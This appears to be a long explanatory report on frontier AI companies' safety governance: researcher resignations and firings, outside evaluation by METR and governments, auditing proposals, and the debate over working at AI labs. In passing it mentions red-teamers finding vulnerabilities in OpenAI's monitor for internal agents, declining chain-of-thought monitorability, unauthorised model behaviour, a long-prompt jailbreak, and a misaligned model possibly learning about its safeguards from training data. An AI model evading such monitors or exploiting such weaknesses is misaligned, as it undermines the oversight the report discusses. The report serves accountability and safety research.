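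Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI that April, said he had given up his equity so that he could criticise the company freely. Few people could afford to do the same, so public statements by former staff probably understate how many had similar doubts. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements against safety concerns, but people who still own shares in a company have a financial reason not to criticise it.

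OpenAI has also moved safety leaders to other work. In July 2024 it reassigned Aleksander Mądry, who led the team that prepared for catastrophic risks, to research on AI reasoning. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down the following spring to become an intern on a healthcare applications team. Candela said he wanted to get back to building things, and there is no reason to doubt it. OpenAI announced neither change publicly. It also put all safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms, so the system depends less on any one leader staying. But the short terms also give leaders less time to build the authority to oppose a launch.

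Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. In a public letter, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, and that people inside the company constantly felt pressure to set aside what mattered most. The letter is good evidence of how one senior researcher felt, but it gave no example of a decision that had gone wrong, so outsiders can't use it to check anything Anthropic did.

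Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September had a larger effect. He said he did not want to take part in a race to build self-improving AI, and he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He objected to the race itself, including Anthropic's part in it, so more chips for safety research would not have met his objection. According to Ghaffary, his departure drove a surge of public anxiety about AI. Within days Amodei published his call for a slowdown, and Anthropic released its figures on computing power later that week. It is hard to know how much Coxon influenced either, because other companies' incidents with AI agents were causing alarm at the same time.

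Most of the well-known resignations are from OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers at Google DeepMind may have fewer complaints, or they may just be more likely to leave quietly.

### The firings at OpenAI

At the end of September or start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, Korbak was on the safety team and the other two worked on alignment. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR when it investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face. He and Balesni had led an influential paper on monitoring chains of thought, and Korbak had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor them.

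An OpenAI spokesperson said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and the company later described a breach of trust. It said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It did not say what information was involved.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the researchers' accounts at length. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He learned only verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and nobody specified what he had said or when. Talking to METR was his job, he wrote, and he believed the real reason was his warnings about monitoring. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was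 speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean the company suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems easy to monitor, and the researchers wrote in their letter to OpenAI that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang warned remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next".

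Their letter, dated 8 October, made recommendations that OpenAI could accept without admitting anything. It asked the company to bring in outside safety auditors as promised, preserve the ability to monitor its most capable models, and let its researchers keep talking openly with the rest of the field. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed". thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI would have expressed support for these requests whether or not it meant it, so the reply is weak evidence of its intentions.

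Both accounts could be true. The researchers may have broken a rule about information, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly because it found them troublesome. To tell, an outsider would need to know how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rule but had not criticised the company, and nobody has published that information.

The context is also mixed. OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra that same week, so its leaders were willing to act on warnings even when doing so cost the company money. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Wang and 1,385 others had signed a public petition asking the US government to slow AI development. She guessed that the others made up 8–10% of frontier company staff, and most of them presumably kept their jobs. If OpenAI did punish the three for their views, general criticism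 of AI was probably not the reason. Their dealings with particular outsiders or their warnings about particular models would be more likely reasons.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the two Superalignment researchers OpenAI fired in 2024, says the company dismissed him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. thezvi thinks this history made scepticism of OpenAI reasonable, and reports that most outsiders who discussed the October firings believed the researchers. But thezvi also accepts that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons for not publishing the details of a personnel case.

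OpenAI has been disclosing more during the same period. In September it promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models and published six at once. OpenAI decides what those reports contain, whereas Korbak and Balesni's jobs required them to discuss unfinished and embarrassing matters with people OpenAI did not control. A company needs some rules for that work, because details of its models could help competitors or attackers. But if staff learn about a rule only when someone loses a job, cautious people will share less than the rule allows, even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. The researchers' letter therefore asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

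## Checks by people outside the company

OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026, and part of the dispute was over what one of them had told METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Outside evaluators don't depend on the company for their careers, but they can judge only what its staff are allowed to show them. The value of an outside check depends on who picks the evaluator, what the evaluator is allowed to see and publish, and who can act on the result. So far, the company under review has mostly decided these things.

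### Reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), an outside reviewer can receive a private version of a Risk Report and publish comments on it. The comments cover the quality of the reasoning, whether there is enough information to judge the risks, and whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. Anthropic picks the reviewer after consulting its board. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, has had to approve the choice.

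Under the independence rules, the reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their managers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic. The company says it won't use teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them.

A reviewer sees almost the whole report, because Anthropic can withhold information only when the law requires it or when it must do so to protect its legal rights. Fear of a leak is not a valid reason to withhold anything. Reviewers can't publish confidential information, but they are free to criticise the report and the company's conduct.

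The timing is weaker. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer first approve the report. Anthropic then gives it to the board and the Trust, sends it to the reviewer within a week of that, and asks for comments within 30 days. The public might therefore not see a serious objection until more than a month after the decision. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report.

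Reviews are also compulsory only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge the conclusion. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The Trust can order a review even when one isn't compulsory, which matters most when the company would rather not have one.

METR began reviewing Anthropic's reports before these rules existed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the risk that a model acting on its own might contribute to a later catastrophe. A second review, of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, followed in March 2026.

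The third review best shows what an outsider can add. In February 2026 Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) replied in May that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

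METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had had only the February evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 came out, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR publicly called Anthropic's argument inadequate, even while agreeing that the risk was very low. But some of the later evidence existed only because Anthropic had already released the model, and evidence of that kind isn't available when a company is deciding whether to release a new one.

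Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR published an updated review to cover them. So the review affected what Anthropic wrote, though there is no sign that it affected a decision about a model.

### A report with most of the evidence removed

Six months later METR's main objection looked prescient. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said its models had not crossed the threshold for automated research, which they would do if AI doubled the pace of progress. The company invited METR to examine that claim, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, and gave its staff 11 weeks inside. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.)

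Most public information about the terms comes from METR's own account, which thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes at length. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, and internal surveys, and it interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers, who METR believed knew more about the subject than anyone else at the company, collected and analyzed data for METR. Their help was valuable, but it meant METR relied partly on the company's own experts.

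METR found that scores on Anthropic's main capability index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to 80,000 Hours, METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but said colleagues wrote the report, read it alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had probably already crossed the policy's threshold. Her opinion has no formal effect because Anthropic makes the decision.

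METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that some of them depended on redacted material, but readers mostly can't check its reasons for them.

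Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. Both reasons are plausible and would justify the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which one mattered more. McCandlish also wrote that he leads much of Anthropic's safety work. He oversees large-scale training too, and like the other founders he owns a large stake in the company.

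McCandlish promised a report on how Anthropic measures up to its own policy. thezvi wants Congress to see METR's full version and endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Congress might interpret the report differently than Anthropic does, and unlike METR, it has the power to demand the missing pages.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies let embedded evaluators check their safety practices and report incidents. He wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Embedded evaluation is meant to last longer than METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, which were a separate project.

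The companies offered evaluators less freedom in private than in public, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One idea was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work, and another was to stop anyone embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time. Anthropic said Reuters hadn't described all its discussions accurately. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of evaluators' reports.

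The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can demand redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can dispute those redactions publicly without revealing what they cover. These terms are considerably better than those for the November report, under which Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public.

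METR's evaluators still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Withholding customer data protects users, but it also removes some of the best evidence of how models behave in real use. Without the architecture details, METR couldn't fully check a claim that a model's architecture was not the reason it had become harder to monitor.

METR is the only evaluator so far in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in that tier, is reviewing the chapter of the August Risk Report on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and talking to Hugging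 Face.

Anthropic compared the scheme to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, but METR has less power than a bank regulator. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change and that the bank can't replace. METR can publish an alarming finding, but Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer would still decide what to do about it, and Anthropic could decline to renew the arrangement.

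OpenAI has also promised embedded evaluators, and outsiders have already done some comparable work there. One METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and METR announced in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities. METR had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. But RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a summary of Reuters' reporting, says that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the Hugging Face incident. The researchers said their main conclusions remained. A company can change how worried readers feel without changing the conclusions, so an evaluator's right to choose its own wording also matters.

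Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have announced an equivalent scheme. It has taken part in pilot risk assessments with METR, as have Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. One reader, citing a footnote about the terms of the assessments, commented that companies could leave the process silently and that METR avoided some unflattering claims to preserve its working relationships. METR stood by its conclusions but wanted clearer standards for what companies disclose to assessors and to the public.

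### Testing by governments

A government institute doesn't need a company's money, and ministers, not the company, decide who runs it. It may also have access to classified knowledge about weapons that a non-profit lacks. These are advantages over private evaluators, but an institute still needs access to the model.

In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which it had previously worked with, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, cites people who told the Financial Times that this caused concern inside the institute and the wider government. Other outsiders, including METR, did test versions of the model before launch. Anthropic chose which outsiders took part, and the institute couldn't insist on testing the model. There seems to be no similar public case involving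 OpenAI or Google DeepMind, though a quiet refusal might never reach the press.

Legal duties to give access would remove that choice, but only if they were specific. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means in practice. Governments may also not welcome unfavourable test results, because they want AI companies to invest in the country or because their defence ministries use the companies' models.

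### Turning evaluation into auditing

The most detailed plan for fixing these weaknesses, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), is based partly on financial auditing. It proposes that outside experts verify what companies claim about safety and security, and judge their practices against agreed standards. The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions. Auditors could examine model internals, training processes and how the company divides its computing power, so they could check a figure like Anthropic's 6% for safety research.

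The plan has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly one system, relying heavily on information from the company | Best current practice; proposed starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Assess risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Proposed near-term goal for the leading companies |
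| AAL-3 | Take still fewer of the company's claims on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out any deception by the company that would change the result | Not yet feasible |

METR's recent work at Anthropic probably falls between the first two levels, because METR saw a lot of information but relied on company staff to gather and explain it. No current arrangement could reliably catch a company determined to deceive its evaluators.

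To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues would require them to disclose their financial relationships. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. Auditors would choose their own tests and criteria. A separate non-profit, modelled on the body that oversees company auditors in the United States, would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Audit findings would lapse when the facts behind them changed, which is sensible when companies release new models every few weeks.

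The hardest problem is how to pay auditors. Financial auditors usually take fees from the companies they audit, which gives those who want to be rehired a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives. Several of the paper's nearly 50 authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which assess AI models and might gain work if companies had to commission audits. This possible conflict of interest is another reason to want a separate body to inspect the auditors, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

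On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of AI companies signed an accord that included independent evaluations but, according to RBC-Ukraine, gave no clear instructions on how to carry them out. More than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking for full independence, broad access and protection from retaliation. Reuters reported that the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before knowing exactly what those standards are.

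None of the six seems to have named an auditor for this purpose in the first days after the announcement. Anthropic's existing evaluators might count, though nobody has said so. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already employ many safety researchers, so the requirement for internal teams changes little there. Those teams will still work for the companies whose models they judge.

The arrangements leave different conflicts in place:

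| Arrangement | Who picks the outsider | Conflict it reduces | Conflict it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a Risk Report | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | Staff are no longer the only judges of their own argument | Executives decide first and can redact the public version |
| Embedded evaluators | The company | The company has less control over which findings become public | The evaluator needs the company's goodwill to stay |
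| Government testing | The government, if the company agrees to take part | The tester doesn't need the company's money | The company can refuse; governments may want the industry to succeed |
| Auditors under the White House deadlines | The company | Someone outside checks the company's claims | The auditor may want to be rehired |

### The outsiders' own conflicts

Defenders of self-assessment can fairly reply that outsiders have interests too. In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass made that case against METR in a post on X that drew nearly 5 million views. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, Bass traced METR's support back to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose charitable money includes Anthropic shares. Bass alleged that this explained METR's "curiously positive" reviews, and that the same money paid for alarming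 journalism that raised the value of the shares. Protos did not check his claims.

Forbes reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, and later estimated it at up to 0.8% of the company. Anthropic listed in November at roughly $2 trillion, which would make 0.8% worth about $16 billion, though later share issues or sales could have reduced the stake. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in the couple's foundation and bring no personal benefit. As with the Anthropic founders' pledges, this arrangement removes the private gain but leaves an interest in a higher share price.

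The link from those shares to METR is weaker. Bass said that Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving supported METR. The two are legally separate but closely connected. Good Ventures' latest tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets, but it groups private investments together, so it doesn't name Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. Protos cites no particular grant from either body to METR. Coefficient Giving also has a family tie to Anthropic, as its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

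METR's record also doesn't fit the accusation very well. In May it told Anthropic that its evidence was inadequate, and in November it published a finding that many people read as a warning. Bass could answer that alarming reports raise Anthropic's value by making its models sound powerful. But if both reassuring and alarming reviews count as evidence of bias, it is hard to think of a review that would count as evidence against bias.

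METR says it has never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company, and Protos reports that it refuses funding from AI companies in general. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It accepts free access to models and free use of them, for engineering as well as for evaluations. The free use is worth money, though METR could probably afford fewer tests if it had to pay. METR depends more on the access, because it could replace a donor but only Anthropic can let it study unreleased Claude models. An offended company could therefore end METR's most valuable work by withdrawing access.

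Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers cover shares owned by the reviewing organisation, its reviewers and their managers, but not shares owned by the organisation's donors. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* describes similar conditions for embedded evaluators, who can't hold Anthropic's shares or take its funding. The disclosure rule that Brundage and colleagues propose would close much of the gap if it covered donors as well as clients, because readers could then see how much of an evaluator's income comes from people who own part of the company it is judging.

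## The argument over working where models are trained

Evaluators such as METR study frontier models without working for the companies that build them. Many people who share their worries about AI could work at those companies instead, and have argued for years about whether they should, mostly on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as possible.

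The argument tends to mix five independent claims. Joining a company gives a researcher better access to models, and perhaps some influence over what the company does. It may also speed up the race to build more powerful AI, make the company look more responsible than it is, and change the researcher's own views.

### The case for joining

Nick Joseph, then Anthropic's head of training, defended building models in *Nick Joseph on whether Anthropic's AI safety policy is up to the task*, an interview recorded in May 2024. He said much safety research needs capable models, so he didn't see capabilities and safety as separate tracks in a race. For example, Anthropic's safety researchers had found that very long prompts could get around the safeguards on Claude and other models. They could test this only because models that accept such prompts already existed.

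Joseph accepted that capabilities work might speed up something dangerous. He advised people considering it to ask a company's staff how the work leads to a better outcome, and to check the answer with safety researchers inside and outside the company. He also advised them to look at the company's track record and governance, and to judge whether it will follow that plan over the next five years.

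An episode before the launch of Claude 3 Opus reassured Joseph about his own job. A critical research project was short of people, so Ethan Perez, one of Anthropic's safety leads, and most of his team worked on it for two weeks. Joseph took this as a sign that the safety team also wanted Anthropic to stay at the frontier. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because people who disagreed would have been less likely to join Anthropic. A critic could also cite the episode as an example of a company drawing its safety researchers into building the product.

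80,000 Hours, the non-profit that published the interview, gives career advice and runs a job board. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company* (2024), it says "it's complicated". It thinks jobs aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk can be among the best available, even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall. It advises against most other jobs, which mainly help the company go faster, unless the applicant has great trust in the leadership. It also doubts the common excuse that somebody else would do the work anyway, because a company's first choice is probably better at the job than its second and would therefore do more harm if the job is harmful.

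Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is more positive about safety teams. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that many safety measures nobody opposes happen slowly, or never, unless a safety team pushes for them. He said this is because staff are busy, companies don't usually employ anyone to look for missed opportunities across the whole business, and many machine-learning engineers prefer to fix today's problems. He used to assume that a company would already be doing anything profitable and would block anything that wasn't, leaving a safety team little to add, but he now thinks this is very wrong.

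### The case against

In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024), Remmelt Ellen argued that even safety research at these companies does harm on balance. Ellen started from the premise that safety methods can't catch up while other engineers keep making models more complex and connecting them to more systems. Ellen also argued that the research helps companies sell their models, and that studies of dangerous abilities can inspire colleagues to develop those abilities. In Ellen's view, competition also changes what managers ask of staff, who can comply or lose their jobs. Ellen added that a company that looks serious about safety finds it easier to recruit idealists and lobby politicians.

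Benjamin Hilton, replying for 80,000 Hours, disagreed and said that for some readers the best career step could be a job at one of these companies "even in non-safety roles". Ellen objected that many people would click through from the job board without reading the organisation's careful article, and asked for a warning on each listing. 80,000 Hours staff have since said that the board links to the article beside such listings and that their policy is not to post capabilities roles at frontier companies. The criticism seems to have had some effect, although the organisation still recommends safety roles.

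Another reply defended even capabilities jobs. The commenter argued that if people who worry about AI turn these jobs down, people who worry less will take them, and the beliefs of the whole company will shift. The commenter added that engineers may see more of what a company is building than its safety staff do, and that engineers' worries are harder to dismiss. Ellen argued that a company can easily replace one person who refuses but would notice if a whole community did, and wanted organisations like 80,000 Hours to say publicly that the work was wrong.

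Joe Rogero made a similar argument in June 2025 in *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab*, where he says he always answers no when software engineers ask whether they should. Rogero works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants a halt to the development of superhuman AI. He argues that most company safety work "enables or excuses continued scaling" while leaving the hard problems of alignment alone, though he doesn't expect companies to force safety researchers into capabilities work. He judges companies by whether they would notice that their efforts were failing and stop, and he concluded that every major company failed this test.

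One reader asked how anyone would align AI if the leading companies had no alignment researchers. Rogero answered that a handful of researchers would not be enough, and that Anthropic could not delay a model for long even if they advised it. He also thought that if outsiders wrote a manual for flawless alignment, the companies' engineers could probably follow it. He has written that he supports many kinds of alignment research, and that he expects most to fail but still be worth exploring.

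Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research holds a position between these. He agrees that much of the safety work at AI companies follows commercial incentives and does little to reduce the risk of AI takeover, but thinks some of it exists for other reasons. He says some researchers knowingly choose work that will go into the product because they think a stronger company is good for the world. Others find that commercially useful projects get more support, or come to believe that a project matters more for safety than it does. On this view, an applicant can learn more from a particular team's history, including what it has dropped and why, than from the company's name.

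Nanda thinks safety work that never makes a model better is probably bad safety work, because its purpose is to make models do what people want. He would therefore not criticize a project for making models better, but would ask whether it advances safety more than capabilities. This does not resolve Greenblatt's concern, because a project can pass Nanda's test and still have no bearing on takeover.

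### Access and influence

To back up their claim about access, supporters need safety results that made a difference and that only insiders could have obtained. Google DeepMind's experiments on the origins of Gemini's habits come close to meeting this standard, while the neuron studies of late 2026 show how much outsiders can do with open-weight models. Rogero credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with landmark research, but he objects that the companies will also use it to advance capabilities and that a researcher's contract may forbid taking an insight elsewhere.

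*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that insiders have more direct access to the systems that matter. A university group has to persuade a company to adopt its method, whereas a company team can build it in. Nanda's account of how Google DeepMind makes such decisions suggests that getting a method adopted is hard even for insiders. A technique has to work on a problem that people care about, avoid harming the model's performance, and be inexpensive to run and easy to add. He imagines a "Golden Rule Gemini", in which engineers strengthen the model's internal concept of being ethical. The mathematics would be trivial, but someone would have to change code that many teams share and convince all of them that the change was safe.

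Google DeepMind has added probes to the Gemini models that customers use, so its safety researchers have cleared these hurdles at least once. Rohin Shah, who leads safety and alignment research there, told Wiblin in December 2025 that company safety teams are "probably the biggest force" in what technically happens to make AI safe. He advises outsiders to treat companies as apathetic rather than hostile, because a company can make only a few safety changes at a time and needs to be shown exactly how to make them. But when Wiblin asked which outside work had helped most, Shah named methods for controlling untrusted models from Redwood Research, which influenced Google DeepMind without its staff taking jobs there.

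The record is mixed on whether insiders can influence a company's general direction. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers objected, but it had also left its Superalignment team short of chips and fired researchers who dealt with outsiders. Insiders have sometimes stopped a particular release, but there is much less evidence that anyone below top leadership has changed how fast a company trains new models.

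Joseph's test can now be applied to Anthropic. In 2024 he liked the Responsible Scaling Policy because it put safety teams under the same pressure as product teams, since the company could not ship a dangerous model without safeguards. When his interviewer asked about a clause that let Anthropic go ahead if a less careful competitor was outpacing it, Joseph called that a last resort. Less than two years later Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause, partly because competitors might carry on. That gave anyone who had joined because of the pledge good reason to reconsider. The six-week delay to pretraining that Dario Amodei announced in November counts in the company's favour.

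Shah would put less weight on pledges because the best course of action changes as research does. A few years ago, many safety researchers wanted to add papers on alignment to pretraining data so that models would be better at alignment research. Now many would rather remove them, partly because a misaligned model could learn about the safeguards from them. This is a good reason not to promise to use a particular technique, but a weaker reason not to promise to hold back a model until its safeguards are adequate, which remains sensible whichever techniques researchers prefer.

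### Speeding up the race

Joining a company does more harm if people, rather than chips or data, limit how fast it moves. Joseph said in 2024 that people and time were the bottlenecks, which supports the critics, as do the salaries companies pay. The bottlenecks may have changed now that AI agents do a growing share of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI. No company has published how much faster its projects went when it added staff, which would settle the question.

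80,000 Hours suggested that moving faster now might make progress more gradual, because if chips accumulate while research is delayed, later progress could be very sudden. Ellen replied that chips don't accumulate on their own, because AI companies' orders drive production. 80,000 Hours also suggested that a careful company could move fast enough to keep careless ones out. Ellen responded that OpenAI's speed with ChatGPT hadn't stopped Google from competing.

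Some evidence also suggests that one company's restraint achieves little. In early 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after a dispute with Anthropic, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). But this case involved only the sale of existing models. If a leading company stopped training, its rivals might quickly take over its customers but still need months to match its research.

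### A break-even calculation

In the comments on Rogero's post, two readers tried to quantify the effect of joining. One argued that the case against joining fails if the companies have even a 20% chance of creating aligned superintelligence, because raising that to 20.01% would be an incredible accomplishment for one person. The other supposed that non-profit researchers, given enough time, would solve the problem with 80% probability. If the recruit also sped Anthropic up, the non-profits would have less time. This reader wrote that the recruit would do net harm if that lowered the non-profits' chance by at least 0.0025 percentage points.

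The comment doesn't derive the 0.0025, but it follows if the two chances are independent and success by either group is enough. Let p be the company's chance and q the non-profits'. The chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.84

Raising p helps only where the non-profits would have failed, and lowering q hurts only where the company would have failed. The recruit therefore breaks even when

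(1 − q) × gain in p = (1 − p) × loss in q

0.2 × 0.01 = 0.8 × 0.0025

The exchange began with the company's chance of success, p, but p hardly affects the result. If p were 1% instead of 20%, the break-even loss would be 0.0020 points. The result depends much more on q. In the table, the recruit always adds 0.01 points to a company's 20% chance of success.

| Non-profits' chance, given enough time | Loss at which the recruit breaks even | Loss as a share of the non-profits' chance |
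|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.0025 points | 1 in 32,000 |
| 50% | 0.0063 points | 1 in 8,000 |
| 20% | 0.0100 points | 1 in 2,000 |
| 5% | 0.0119 points | about 1 in 420 |

The last column is probably the better guide, because losing time would take away some proportion of whatever chance the non-profits have. A recruit who thinks they have a 5% chance can do about 76 times as much proportional damage before breaking even as one who thinks they have an 80% chance.

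The loss can be expressed as time. If an extra year would add five points to the non-profits' chance, which is another invented figure, then 0.0025 points is worth about four hours. In the 80% case, a recruit who brought superintelligence forward by more than four hours would have done net harm. Four hours is very little time, but a gain of 0.01 points is also very small.

The calculation also assumes that companies would use an outside solution if one existed. If they used it only half the time, the break-even loss in the 80% case would rise sixfold, to 0.015 points. Rogero's remark about the manual supports the original assumption, but Nanda's account of getting a technique into Gemini is evidence against it.

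The reader who favoured joining called such probabilities unrealistic and complained that critics hide their real premise, which is that companies will fail at alignment and non-profits can succeed. The answer does depend on that premise. The critic defended it by arguing that company leaders don't seriously intend to solve alignment and would obstruct research that hurt profits. The reader replied that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and predicted that successful alignment work would look like ordinary machine learning, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. If so, the companies are well placed to do it. Neither side had evidence for a figure like 80%, and it is hard to imagine what could provide it before someone solves alignment.

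### Credibility and drift

Critics say that a good safety team makes a company look safer than it is. Evidence for this would be investors, politicians or recruits treating a company more favorably because of its safety staff. One reader asked 80,000 Hours whether its recommendations made companies look better, and whether the benefit of having careful people inside outweighed that harm. Hilton's published reply to Ellen doesn't address this question.

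OpenAI shut its Superalignment team in 2024 and later its mission alignment team, as Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) noted, yet it has stayed among the leading companies. This rough test suggests that a safety team's reputation helps a company less than the critics think, though OpenAI kept many other safety researchers. Staff can also lend their credibility to warnings about AI, which get more attention when people who build it have signed them.

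The ideal evidence on drift would compare recruits' views before they joined and several years later with those of similar people who stayed outside, but nobody seems to have collected it. The existing evidence is mostly testimony. Rogero, for example, cites Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, on how the pressure to advance capabilities distorts people's thinking. A reader of Holly Elmore's post *Selling out to AI companies is bad* suspected that almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them. They can't all be right, but some can, and a team leader is more likely to be right than a new recruit among thousands of colleagues.

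Insiders' forecasts are easier to check. In December 2025, Shah's median estimate was that monitoring chains of thought would remain useful for another four or five years. Nine months later, OpenAI reported that its ability to monitor GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought had decreased substantially. The method hasn't failed entirely. One estimate also can't show that working at Google DeepMind made Shah too optimistic, and many outsiders also underestimated how fast AI would advance in 2026. Scoring forecasts from many insiders and outsiders would show whether working at a company shifts people's judgement, and in which direction.

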